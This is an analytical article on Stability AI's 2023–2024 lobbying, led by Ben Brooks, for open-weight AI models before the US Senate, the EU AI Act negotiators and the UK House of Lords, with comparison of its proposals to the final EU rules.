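# Stability AI's public policy work on open models under Ben Brooks

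## Stability AI, Ben Brooks and the case for open models

Stability AI is a London company that develops generative AI models, which produce images, text, audio or video. Its best-known product is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone has been able to download, run and alter since 2022. In 2023 and 2024, the company lobbied governments to keep this kind of release lawful and practical. It proposed amendments to the European Union's AI Act, gave evidence to the UK Parliament and answered a US government consultation. Ben Brooks, its head of public policy, led the work. The company's core arguments changed little from one government to another.

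### The company and its business

Emad Mostaque, who had worked at hedge funds and on crypto projects, co-founded Stability in 2019. University teams in Europe published the research behind Stable Diffusion. According to Sifted, Stability made its name by helping to fund the model's training. It took over exclusive development of the model in 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that the company reached a valuation of $1 billion that year.

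Stability gave its main product away and sold related services. It charged partners for adapting its models to particular jobs, and it sold access to models running on its own machines, through applications and an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). The income from these services did not cover the company's costs. Fortune (2023) reported that in October 2023, when the chipmaker Intel invested just under $50 million, Stability was spending about $8 million a month on bills and payroll. Revenue in August had been $1.2 million, and Mostaque expected $3 million for November. Investors pressed management about the company's finances, the company explored a sale, and Mostaque stepped down as chief executive in March 2024. Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte took over as interim co-chief executives.

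Stability had a commercial stake in what it told governments. A rule that adds a fixed cost to every model release burdens a company with Stability's finances more than it burdens Google. This helps explain why the company cared so much about compliance costs, though it is no reason to dismiss its arguments.

### Ben Brooks

Brooks studied law and history at the University of Sydney. Before moving into AI, he worked in industries where companies often need a regulator's approval to operate. According to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, he set up Uber's regulatory advocacy function, worked on airspace and automated-vehicle rules at Google's drone delivery service Wing, and helped the chief policy officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase develop the company's long-term vision for digital assets.

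In *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, a 2026 interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, Brooks recalled that he first got involved by contacting the team building Stable Diffusion, after a congresswoman had written to the White House asking for export controls to stop its release. She was probably Anna Eshoo. The Foundation for American Innovation says her letter compared Stability unfavourably with OpenAI and pointed to degrading pornography that users of the forum 4chan had made with the model.

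Brooks held the Stability post by 12 July 2023, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on copyright. The company announced his hiring after the DEF CON security conference that August. He was still there in July 2024, when the Berkman Klein Center (2024), Harvard's internet research institute, named him as a fellow from 1 September. AI Frontiers' *Ben Brooks* describes him as a fellow and lists his article of 31 August 2025, which argued that the most capable models should be open. At the time of the 2026 interview, he had recently taken a full-time job leading public policy at Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source image generator startup Black Forest Labs raises $300M* (2025), the company's founders, Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann, had helped to develop Stable Diffusion before they started the company in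 2024.

### Weights, licences and the word "open"

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. A unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ computes $f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$, where $f$ is a fixed function, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the numbers $w$ and $b$ across the whole network until its outputs fit the training data. The $w$'s are called weights, the $b$'s biases, and both are parameters, but in policy debates "weights" usually means all of them. Anyone who has the weights and the accompanying code can run the model.

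Developers make a base model by training it from scratch on a very large dataset. For Stable Diffusion this was a filtered set of two billion captioned images from LAION-5B, a public index that a European nonprofit compiled. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to change how the model behaves. An architect might fine-tune an image model on one practice's drawings for a tiny fraction of what the base model cost to train.

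In a note to his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* of November 2023, Brooks defined an "open" model as any model with publicly available parameters. This definition does not address the licence. Stable Diffusion was released under the Open Responsible AI License (OpenRAIL), which prohibits unlawful, exploitative or misleading uses. A free and open-source licence in the strict sense lets anyone use the work for any purpose, study it, change it and share it, so a licence that forbids certain uses does not qualify. Some other open models have licences that are further from this standard. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records that Black Forest Labs published the weights of its FLUX.2-dev model under a non-commercial licence.

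Brooks was not always careful with the difference. In his July 2023 testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, he referred to the developer of a "free and open model" and, two pages later, cited OpenRAIL's prohibitions as a safeguard. The slip matters because the AI Act ties some of its exemptions to the licence instead of treating all public weights alike. The licence is also limited as a safeguard. Stability cannot see what people do with a copy on their own computers, so the prohibitions mostly restrain people who were willing to obey them.

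### The case for publishing weights

On 13 May 2023, ahead of a hearing on AI oversight, Stability AI (2023) sent a paper to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The paper is the fullest early statement of Stability's position. Mostaque signed the covering letter. Brooks made the same arguments, sometimes in the same sentences, in his testimony that July and his statement that November.

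Stability's first argument for open models was that they allow outside scrutiny. A university that has the weights can run any test without asking the developer, and can study the model's internal computation as well as its answers. With a closed model, the university sees only what the developer chooses to show, so Stability argued that managing the risk then depends on trusting the developer.

Model weights do not contain a record of the training data, so a researcher who wants to know whether a dataset underrepresents a community or includes illegal images needs the dataset itself. In May, Stability argued for both open models and open datasets. By August, in his *Response to questions from Senator Tillis* (2023), Brooks accepted that developers may keep their datasets closed, though he thought they should still screen them for unsafe content and bias. The index entry for FLUX.2-dev notes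 that no list of data sources was found. Brooks also conceded in November that, even with full access to the weights, it can be hard to understand how a model arrives at a particular output. He expected standardised performance tests to be essential, and outsiders can run many of those on a closed model through its API. The scrutiny argument for open models is therefore strongest for research on a model's internals and much weaker for everyday testing.

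Brooks also argued that open models make it cheaper to enter the market. He cited OpenAI's figure of $100 million for training GPT-4. A start-up that builds on published weights avoids that expense and pays only for fine-tuning and running the model. Stability compared this with Linux, the open-source operating system that runs many of the world's servers, and with Android, which it said ran on 72 percent of smartphones. The comparison works less well for producing base models than for building on them, because many contributors can improve Linux piece by piece, whereas a base model comes from one expensive training run that somebody has to fund. Stability's own accounts show how precarious that funding can be. If the few companies that publish strong base models stop doing so, developers can keep using the old weights but will get no new ones.

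Third parties can also use open weights to make models safer. A raw base model is prone to bias, misinformation and toxic output, and Brooks pointed out that developers can reduce these faults by fine-tuning, which takes little computing power. The main difficulty is that someone else can use the same technique to remove a safeguard. Brooks acknowledged in November 2023 that open models pose particular challenges for preventing misuse, and he was more specific in the a16z interview. He said people can run an open model without a hosted service's filters and, with enough data, computing power and expertise, can partly undo the safeguards inside it. He also said the developer can hardly withdraw a faulty model once copies are circulating.

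In 2023, Brooks responded to concerns about misuse by listing several layers of defence. Developers filter the training data and fine-tune the model before release; companies that host a model block unsafe prompts and outputs; laws on fraud, abuse and defamation apply to users; and platforms use AI to detect harmful content. The hosting filters don't apply when a user runs the model at home. Work done before release is built into the weights, and there is some evidence that it helps. Black Forest Labs (2026) reported that its training measures cut vulnerabilities in its FLUX.2 models by 77 to 98 percent before release. Those are the developer's own figures, and they describe the models before anyone has tried to retrain them.

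Critics have not been persuaded. In October 2026 Guillaume Princen, the international chief of the AI company Anthropic, told Bloomberg TV that open models carry more risk by definition (Constantin, 2026). Constantin added that the stated position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is narrower. Princen is surely right that, of two otherwise identical models, the open one carries more risk of misuse, because publishing the weights adds ways to use the model and removes controls. The size of the added risk depends on what the model can do. Brooks had asked Congress to assess that added risk and weigh it against the drawbacks of restricting access. Based on the evidence of late 2023, he concluded that the presumption should be to keep existing AI open.

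Stability used the example of a bank to argue that open models make companies less dependent on suppliers. A bank that wants a model for analysis or customer support has to audit it, train it without showing customer records to another company, and keep control of the result. With open weights, it can do all this on its own premises. For confidential data, this is probably the company's strongest claim. But the bank still has to secure and test the model, and often has to pay a cloud provider. (Stability itself relied on Amazon Web Services for computing.) The company took the argument further when it told the senators that open models would give the United States strategic independence and embed American values in critical systems. This was an odd argument for a London company to make, and published weights give every other country the same independence.

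Finally, Stability built small models. Its first StableLM language models had three and seven billion parameters, against 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card, while GPT-3 would need 350. People can therefore run small models on their own machines and keep their data there. The Senate paper called StableLM's performance "surprisingly high" but gave no scores. Openness doesn't depend on size, because a company can keep a small model closed or publish a huge one. Stability told the senators that larger models may pose a greater risk of misuse, so the small size of its models in 2023 was reassuring about its own products but not about open models in general.

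### Who should carry which duty

Stability AI's other main argument was that many organizations are involved in developing and distributing a model. LAION compiled the image index, Amazon supplied computing power and Stability trained the model. Separate companies might then fine-tune it, host it and build the app that a customer uses. Stability listed seven kinds of actor for the Senate, from cloud providers to the social media platforms that spread the output, and asked that any rules take account of them all.

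Brooks argued that how much harm an AI system can do depends largely on its use, so a model that suggests film plots needs less checking than the same model giving medical advice. The developer of an open model may have no contract with the people who deploy it and may not know who they are, so it cannot supervise them or test for uses it doesn't know about. He therefore thought each party's duties should depend on its role, and that a company that puts a model into a medical product should show that the product is reliable. He wanted ordinary product liability principles to determine who pays for harm. Because independent researchers have no compliance departments, he urged caution about mandatory disclosure, notification, audit or licensing requirements.

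Placing duties on deployers works well when the deployer is a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can find and which has good reason to check what it buys, but it works badly for deliberate misuse. If someone makes sexual images of a neighbour on a home computer, there is no company between the developer and the offender, so the duty falls only on the offender. The developer is also partly responsible for having no relationship with that user, because it chose to publish the model. Only the developer can filter the original training data or decide whether to release the model at all. Stability accepted a responsibility to take precautions at that stage but resisted turning them into broad legal requirements.

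### The five suggestions to the Senate

The May 2023 paper ended with proposals for the subcommittee to consider:

1. Authorities could encourage cloud providers to report when customers use their services for very large training runs or for running very large models. Stability pointed to a similar clause in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act.
2. They could write operational and information security guidelines for organisations that develop highly capable, highly adaptable models meeting "predefined criteria for serious risk".
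3. Applications should tell users when they are dealing with AI and get consent before collecting their data for training. Those that give financial, medical or legal advice, or help to make administrative decisions, could face strict performance requirements.
4. Social media platforms should use content authenticity data, such as a tag marking an image as AI-made, when they recommend and moderate posts.
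5. Government should pay for better methods of evaluating models, for public computing resources and possibly for a public foundation model, a broadly capable model that any American organisation could adapt.

Most of this put the burden on large companies or the state, and very little of it on someone who publishes a model from a university office. The public model would also have eased the funding problem, because open development would no longer have depended entirely on companies like Stability.

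The security guidelines are harder to reconcile with the rest. Information security for an AI developer includes stopping outsiders from stealing model weights, and there is little point in protecting weights that the developer then posts online. If some models are dangerous enough to need this protection, they are presumably too dangerous to publish. Stability did not draw that conclusion or propose criteria for identifying such models.

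Mostaque had already gone further than this in public. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He reminded the senators of this in his covering letter, describing it as a call for "greater caution". Signing was consistent with the company's claim to be building practical tools and not pursuing "godlike intelligence". A pause at that level would also have done Stability little harm, because it would have stopped the company's largest competitors but left Stability free to continue developing its seven-billion-parameter models.

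## The proposed amendments to the EU AI Act, 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, first proposed rules for AI systems, meaning finished products and services. It reserved the strictest rules for high-risk systems, which do sensitive work such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. While the European Parliament was preparing its own version, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the Parliament decided to regulate the underlying models too. It adopted its negotiating position in June 2023. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file.

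### The Parliament's text

An EU law begins with recitals, which explain its purpose, followed by binding articles. In the Parliament's text, the recitals and articles on open models were hard to reconcile.

The recitals favoured open source. Under recital 12b, publishing an open-source AI component on an open repository (a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models) should not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service, the two events that trigger most duties in the Act. Under recital 12c, developers of such components should not have to meet requirements aimed at companies that build products from them.

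Article 2(5e) turned some of this into a binding exemption, but its last sentence took foundation models out again. Article 28b then imposed duties on the developer of any foundation model, whatever the licence. Before release, the developer had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, for example with the help of independent experts
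- check the sources of the training data for suitability and bias
- test the model's performance, predictability and security throughout development
- make it possible to measure the model's energy use
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years
- set up a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative AI models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

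It was unclear whether the Article 28b duties applied to someone who merely uploaded a model. Paul Keller raised the problem in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), which the digital policy think tank Open Future published on the day two parliamentary committees adopted the text. Developers had to meet the duties before placing a model on the market or putting it into service, and recital 12b suggested that an upload was neither. But Article 28b expressly covered standalone models under open-source licences. A recital cannot override an article, so a volunteer group deciding whether to publish a model would have been unwise to rely on recital 12b.

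### Stability's three questions

Stability AI responded with *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, a 22-page paper marked "Discussion only". The paper is undated, but Stability mentions talks with EU institutions "over the summer", so the company probably wrote it between the June vote and the political agreement that December. In the opening pages, Stability repeats the case it had made to the US Senate in May, except that open models would now give strategic independence to Europe.

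The amendments classify models by whether the Act regulates them, whether they are on the market or in service, and whether they are used, or intended for use, in a high-risk system.

Stability wanted a narrower definition of "foundation model" in Article 3. The Parliament had defined it as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Stability complained that this was vague and covered weather models and content-moderation classifiers. It seems doubtful that the definition covered these, since a weather model's output is not general, and recital 60g already excluded models built for a narrow set of applications. Stability's replacement still required a broad range of applications, but left a regulator to decide how broad that range had to be and let it add criteria for capability. This could have freed small models from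 the rules, but developers would still have faced uncertainty, because they would have had to wait for the regulator's decision to know whether the Act covered them.

Stability then proposed writing recital 12b's protection for open sharing into the binding definitions. Free and open sharing of a model would count as making it available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", and as putting it into service only if the developer intended it for a high-risk system. This was the most useful change for hobbyists and the easiest to defend, because it followed the Parliament's own recital. It would not have helped Stability much, because the company gave away weights in order to sell hosting and customisation. Recital 12b's examples of commercial activity included charging for technical support and running a platform through which a provider sells other services.

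Stability proposed two levels of duty for models on the market or in service. Under Article 4a, every developer would have to make "best efforts" to follow six general principles, such as human oversight, robustness and transparency. Article 28b would apply only to models that were in a high-risk system or that the developer intended for one. Anyone building a high-risk system would have to use a model that complied with Article 28b, and get the documentation from its developer before releasing the product.

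In high-risk uses, Stability's text might well have steered buyers towards the large suppliers the company was warning about. A recruitment firm, for example, might want to build a CV-screening tool on an open model whose developer never meant it for hiring. The firm would need a compliant model, but the developer would have no duty to comply. The firm couldn't do the work itself, because some of the duties concern data and testing during a training run that is already over. It would have to persuade the developer to help or choose another model, most likely from a company with a compliance department.

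### Inferring intent

Much of the scheme depended on the developer's intent. Stability suggested that authorities infer this from what the developer said the model was suitable for, what contracts or partnerships it had with downstream companies, and what it stood to gain from the release, directly or indirectly, immediately or later. These criteria appear only in the paper's explanatory column, so they would not have become law unless legislators had written them into the Act.

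Some cases are easy under this test. A company whose sales staff offer an adapted model to recruiters intends it for hiring, while a researcher who posts the same model without marketing it or having customers does not. A model advertised by its developer for "any business task" is harder to classify, since hiring is a business task. The test also favors developers who know little about how their models are used. If a developer has no contact with users, an authority has very little evidence of intent, even if somebody will predictably build a hiring tool on the model.

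### Fine-tuners and closed models

Stability's argument about fine-tuners was stronger. Someone who fine-tunes SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, on a few hundred pictures did not collect the original training data and may have no access to it, so they may be unable to check it for bias. They are also unlikely to have the staff for a quality management system. The "state of the art" methods that Article 28b called for may belong to a few rich companies.

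By February 2024, 1,417 outside developers had published 2,036 variants of SDXL on Hugging Face, according to Stability's reply to a US consultation, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Read literally, the Parliament's text would have required each variant that still qualified as a foundation model to have its own documentation, quality management and registration. Stability overstated the point slightly by including registration among the tasks that individuals lack the resources to do.

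Stability's proposed remedy would have relieved many more developers than fine-tuners. It limited Article 28b to models "intended to be used in a high-risk AI system", whether open or closed. OpenAI could have sold access to a closed model for writing and coding and owed only best efforts, unless an authority inferred from its contracts that it also intended the model for hiring or credit scoring. That is hard to reconcile with Stability's statement that commercially released models should face "robust oversight". Stability left the paragraph on generative AI almost unchanged, so a commercial image generator might still have owed safeguards against illegal content and a copyright summary, though the draft is unclear on this.

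### What the rest of the open-source world asked for

EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* made a more restrained proposal. EleutherAI, a research lab that began as a group of volunteers, signed it with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. Stability did not sign it.

They objected to the same two articles in more practical detail. They considered a quality management system the biggest obstacle, because it assumes a final product and staff who know the law. Projects that borrow computing time cannot measure their energy use, since only the owner of the machines can. It was also unclear who would keep documents for ten years if a project was not a legal entity, as was the case with EleutherAI for almost three years.

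The coalition proposed a baseline for every foundation model on the market or in service, covering risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and the generative AI duties. The rest of Article 28b would have applied to models made available on the market, and to models in service that exceeded a threshold set by a new EU AI Office. A company releasing a model commercially would therefore have kept all the duties in the Parliament's text, while Stability's amendments would have required only best efforts from the same company. The coalition sought relief mainly for non-commercial developers, and Stability's draft would have extended it to commercial ones, including Stability itself.

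In *Openness and AI*, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, welcomed the coalition's paper but doubted that intent to commercialise could determine which obligations applied to which developers. It said that well-resourced companies also release models openly, sometimes as a deliberate commercial strategy, and named Stability and Meta as examples. Negotiators on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, faced the same problem, and Mozilla thought the solution there was probably a revenue threshold of 10 to 20 million or more, with room for exceptions. Stability's revenue in August 2023, about $14 million a year, would have been within that range. Mozilla also wanted any exemption to depend on a conventional open-source licence, and said that OpenRAIL-type licences did not meet that standard.

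LAION had organised a separate appeal, *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, before the vote. Its supporters include a European network of AI laboratories, the German AI Association and 27 individuals, but not Stability. Robin Rombach signed as a co-developer of Stable Diffusion and a doctoral candidate at LMU Munich. The letter's requests resembled Stability's: rules proportionate to risk, room for open-source research, and public computing facilities like those Stability proposed to the Senate.

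### The final Act

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The negotiators replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and abandoned the idea of one long list of duties for all of them. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to:

1. keep technical documentation for the authorities
2. give information to companies that build on the model
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
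4. publish a summary of the training content.

Article 54 also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains that a free and open-source licence removes the two documentation duties and the need for a representative. The requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary still apply.

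The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), and the Commission can designate other models. Stability thought compute thresholds were a crude measure of risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, whether or not they publish the weights. Recital 109 limits fine-tuners' duties to the modification itself, so they can add to a model's existing documentation rather than reconstruct it.

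In paragraph 29 of its US comments, Stability welcomed the result with reservations. It said the EU had "ultimately" given open-source developers a partial exemption and narrowed the duties of fine-tuners, but noted that models above $10^{25}$ FLOP got no exception. It also told the US government that the Act had imposed broad testing and registration duties on all models "until the final weeks of negotiation", but this was only the Parliament's negotiating position, which Stability cited as its source.

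Stability did not claim credit in that passage, and the similarities between its paper and the final text do not prove that it influenced the Act. Open Future had called for lighter treatment of open models before the June vote, and the coalition and Mozilla also wanted it. Some of Stability's main ideas are missing from the Act. Developers of general-purpose models have duties under Article 53 regardless of the use they intended. Article 25 exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components for high-risk systems from providing written documentation, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The final Act also does not require developers of ordinary models, open or closed, to reduce risks or check training data for bias, duties that even the coalition's baseline had kept.

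### How the Commission applies it

The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind developers or courts.

As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical of a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. A model that passes this test but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is outside the definition. Weather models, which Stability had worried about, do not pass the test, however much compute their training took, because they do not generate any of these outputs.

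Stability's image models may not reach the Commission's compute threshold. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the technical paper for Stable Diffusion 3, describes models of up to 8 billion parameters trained with up to $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, half the threshold. SDXL is older and probably took less compute.

A fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so for a model of fixed size, the threshold is about a third as many examples as the original training used. A hobbyist with a few hundred pictures will use far fewer, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently come close to the threshold.

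The Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, so it did not adopt recital 12b's view of repositories. However, the legal definition still requires a commercial activity.

The table compares the duties in three cases.

| Case | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Stability's amendments | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist fine-tunes SDXL and uploads the result for free | All of Article 28b on a literal reading; perhaps nothing under recital 12b | Nothing, unless the release is commercial or the hobbyist intends a high-risk use | No general-purpose model duties, because the change uses far less than a third of the original compute |
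| Stability releases SDXL | All of Article 28b | Best efforts under Article 4a, and possibly the generative AI duties; the rest of Article 28b only if Stability intends a high-risk use | Probably no general-purpose model duties, because SDXL is probably below $10^{23}$ FLOP |
| A company builds another developer's model into a hiring tool | Developer: all of Article 28b, plus help for the company. Company: high-risk duties | Developer: Article 28b if it intended such a use. Company: high-risk duties, and it must find a compliant model and get the documentation | Developer: Article 53 duties if the model is general-purpose, fewer if it is open source. Company: high-risk duties from December 2027 |

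### Whether Stability's own licence qualifies

SDXL has an OpenRAIL licence, and the Commission is more permissive about such licences than Mozilla is. Under the Commission's position, a licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but it may include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. OpenRAIL's prohibitions might be acceptable, depending on how strictly the Commission interprets "proportionate".

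Stability's current licence almost certainly would not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. It dates from July 2024 and covers newer models, including the Stable Diffusion 3.5 family. According to Stability AI's *Select a license*, businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue must buy an enterprise licence for commercial use. The European Commission treats a model as monetised, and so outside the exemption, if the developer lets academics use it for free but charges for commercial use or for use above a certain scale. Stability also forbids customers from using its models or their outputs to create a new foundation model, another restriction that has little to do with safety.

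This probably makes no difference for a model below $10^{23}$ FLOP. If Stability releases a larger model under the same terms, it will not qualify for the exemption for open models, even though anyone will be able to download the weights. Stability will then have to meet all the Article 53 duties and, because it is based in London, will need a representative in the EU.

### The rules in December 2026

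The Article 53 duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models put on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems and kept the open-source exemption for general-purpose models. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products.

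Developers of image generators got stricter rules. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create or manipulate non-consensual intimate material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists child sexual abuse material as the other new prohibition. Older systems also had until 2 December 2026 to meet the transparency rules, which require generated images to carry a machine-readable mark. An open-source licence does not exempt a system from the prohibitions or the transparency rules. But these apply to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system, so it is less clear what they require of someone who publishes only the weights.

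## Evidence to the UK Parliament and work with the UK government, 2023–2024

Britain had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In a White Paper of March 2023, the government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, with central teams to coordinate them. That July, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, began an inquiry into large language models and whether this plan was adequate for them. Brooks testified at its first public hearing, on 12 September 2023, as did Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had become chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce eleven weeks earlier. The taskforce was a £100 million government team that assessed the risks of the most advanced models.

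### Three requests

Brooks backed the White Paper. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he argued, as he had in Washington, that risk depends on how a model is used, so it made sense for different regulators to deal with different uses. But he thought sector rules were not enough and asked the government for three more things.

Brooks wanted ministers to make open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy goal. He said the digital economy had ended up with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers, and that AI could become just as concentrated.

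He also wanted public money to reach beyond the handful of companies building the largest models. France had just put €40 million into open-source development, and the government of Abu Dhabi had paid for the most powerful open language model then available, released the week before the hearing. Stability had shown how much a small company could do with somebody else's model. It fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 within days, and by Brooks's account the result was the best-performing open language model in the world for part of August. Adapting the model was cheap, but the British company's success depended heavily on Meta's decision to publish it.

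Finally, Brooks asked for clear copyright rules on training data. The government had dropped a plan to let companies mine text and data for commercial purposes, and had said it would legislate if the AI and creative industries could not agree on a licensing code. Brooks warned that developers would move their work to mainland Europe or North America.

### Hogarth's objections

Hogarth, who was not hostile to open models, started with faults in closed ones that Stability also complained of: secrecy about training data, an advantage for whoever is already ahead, and the need to send sensitive data to an outside supplier. He told the committee that he had once sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour and had "real scar tissue around monopolies".

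He then pointed out that openness is also a business strategy. A company can give away one layer of a technology to undercut a competitor and make its money from another, as Google did with Android when it was trying to catch up with the iPhone. He put Stable Diffusion and Llama in the same category, and Stability's business supports his point. A bank that wants to inspect a model gets the same benefit whatever the developer's motive, but the motive matters more for whether developers will keep releasing open models, and on what terms.

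Hogarth also objected that nobody can withdraw an open model after release, whereas the developer of a closed model has something like an off switch. He compared open release with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them but do not work in the open. He also thought openness could speed up the field when capabilities were already ahead of safety work. As an example of actual harm, he cited malicious users who had fine-tuned open image models, the kind Stability released, to generate child sexual abuse material.

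Brooks said he agreed with a lot of this, including that release is irreversible. He also conceded a weakness that Hogarth had not mentioned. OpenAI does everything itself, from training to the chatbot, but several organisations may share the work on an open model. Brooks said this can cause "a diffusion of responsibility", in which it is unclear who should deal with which risk. But he rejected the idea that the government had to choose between open and closed models.

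### Three kinds of risk

When Baroness Featherstone, a member of the committee, asked what government should do, Brooks said that policymakers often confused three kinds of risk.

One risk was unsuitable deployment, such as a chatbot that gives unreliable financial advice. He regarded this as ordinary product safety, for which the financial or medical regulator should set minimum standards. Another was dangerous new capabilities, typically in the largest models, such as the ability to help synthesise a dangerous molecule. The last was deliberate misuse, which he called a "very complex middle ground". It included unsafe images, disinformation and the search for software vulnerabilities.

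Brooks expected government to have a very important future role in dealing with dangerous capabilities, with "very robust evaluation frameworks". The developer of such a model would have to go through the evaluation "before you can perhaps release or expose that model publicly". He did not say who would run the tests, what would count as failure or who would decide whether the model could be released. Earlier in the hearing he had described evaluation as a way for developers to check for unsafe capabilities and "decide whether we expose or release that model". The two remarks together could mean that the test would be compulsory but the developer would still decide whether to release the model, though the later remark alone comes close to pre-release licensing for the largest models. On either reading, Brooks went further than Stability's paper to the US Senate that May, which had suggested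 only security guidelines for the developers of such models.

The scheme has a gap in how it handles image generators. Brooks proposed compulsory evaluation only for large models with novel capabilities. He classed unsafe images as misuse, for which he offered a set of partial measures. He therefore proposed weaker safeguards against the harm that Hogarth said was already happening.

### Abuse images

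Those measures were the layers of defence Brooks usually described, from work on the model before release to detection on the wider internet. He also told the committee that Stability was joining the White House's voluntary AI commitments that day, and that these covered fine-tuning against unsafe behaviour and tagging AI-generated content.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), cites an October 2023 study by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The foundation found that people could download legal software and make illegal images offline, "with no opportunity for detection". In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory had predicted that realistic adult images would become much easier to generate within a year, and the foundation said this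 was already happening. The committee said AI images were still a small part of the problem but could make it harder for police to identify and help real victims.

The main remaining defences against offline use are the developer's work before release and the criminal law. In November 2022 Stability filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Filtering at this stage is sensible because a model that has learned to depict both children and naked adults can combine the two without having seen an abuse image. But people could keep using the earlier versions, and a determined user can fine-tune the newer model on the kind of images that were removed. The filters on early training data may also have let illegal images through. In December 2023 the Stanford group reported links to suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, the index from which Stable Diffusion's training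 set came.

Stability also signed a joint statement with the UK government in October 2023, in which companies, charities and several other governments promised to work together against AI-generated abuse images. The statement set no conditions for publishing weights.

UK law already treated a computer-made image that looks like an indecent photograph of a child much like a real photograph, so making or possessing one was a crime. In February 2025 the government proposed also making it a crime to possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to create such images. The proposed offence targets people who fine-tune a model for abuse or pass such a model on, and mostly does not affect developers of general base models. Brooks had argued for roughly this division of responsibility. Enforcing the offence depends on the police finding people who may generate images entirely offline.

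### The summit and the competition authority

Stability attended the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit was mainly about the most advanced models, not small image and language models like Stability's. It produced pledges to put more emphasis on safety testing. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute, the successor to Hogarth's taskforce, would lead that testing.

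The company also dealt with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), although all Brooks said about this at the hearing was that he was grateful for its "engagement". The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) page records that the authority opened a review of the market in May 2023 and published its first report on 18 September, six days after Brooks gave evidence. The CMA concluded that a healthy market would need both open and closed models at the frontier. Brooks took the same position, but other companies and academics were also arguing for it.

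### The committee's verdict

The Lords committee published its report on 2 February 2024. It quoted Brooks on search engines and cloud providers and recommended that the government make market competition "an explicit policy objective", almost word for word what he had asked for. This is the clearest sign of Stability's work in any British document of the period. However, the committee did not want ministers to back open models at the expense of closed ones, and it wanted to protect only "low-risk" open developers from stifling rules.

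Stability had also sent written evidence. The committee cited it to support a forecast that open models would probably not overtake the best closed ones within three years but would suit many users who did not need the most advanced capabilities. It cited the same evidence for the lesson that, in digital markets, governments should act before damaging practices become normal. Stability evidently did not object to early intervention, which was likely to target its largest competitors.

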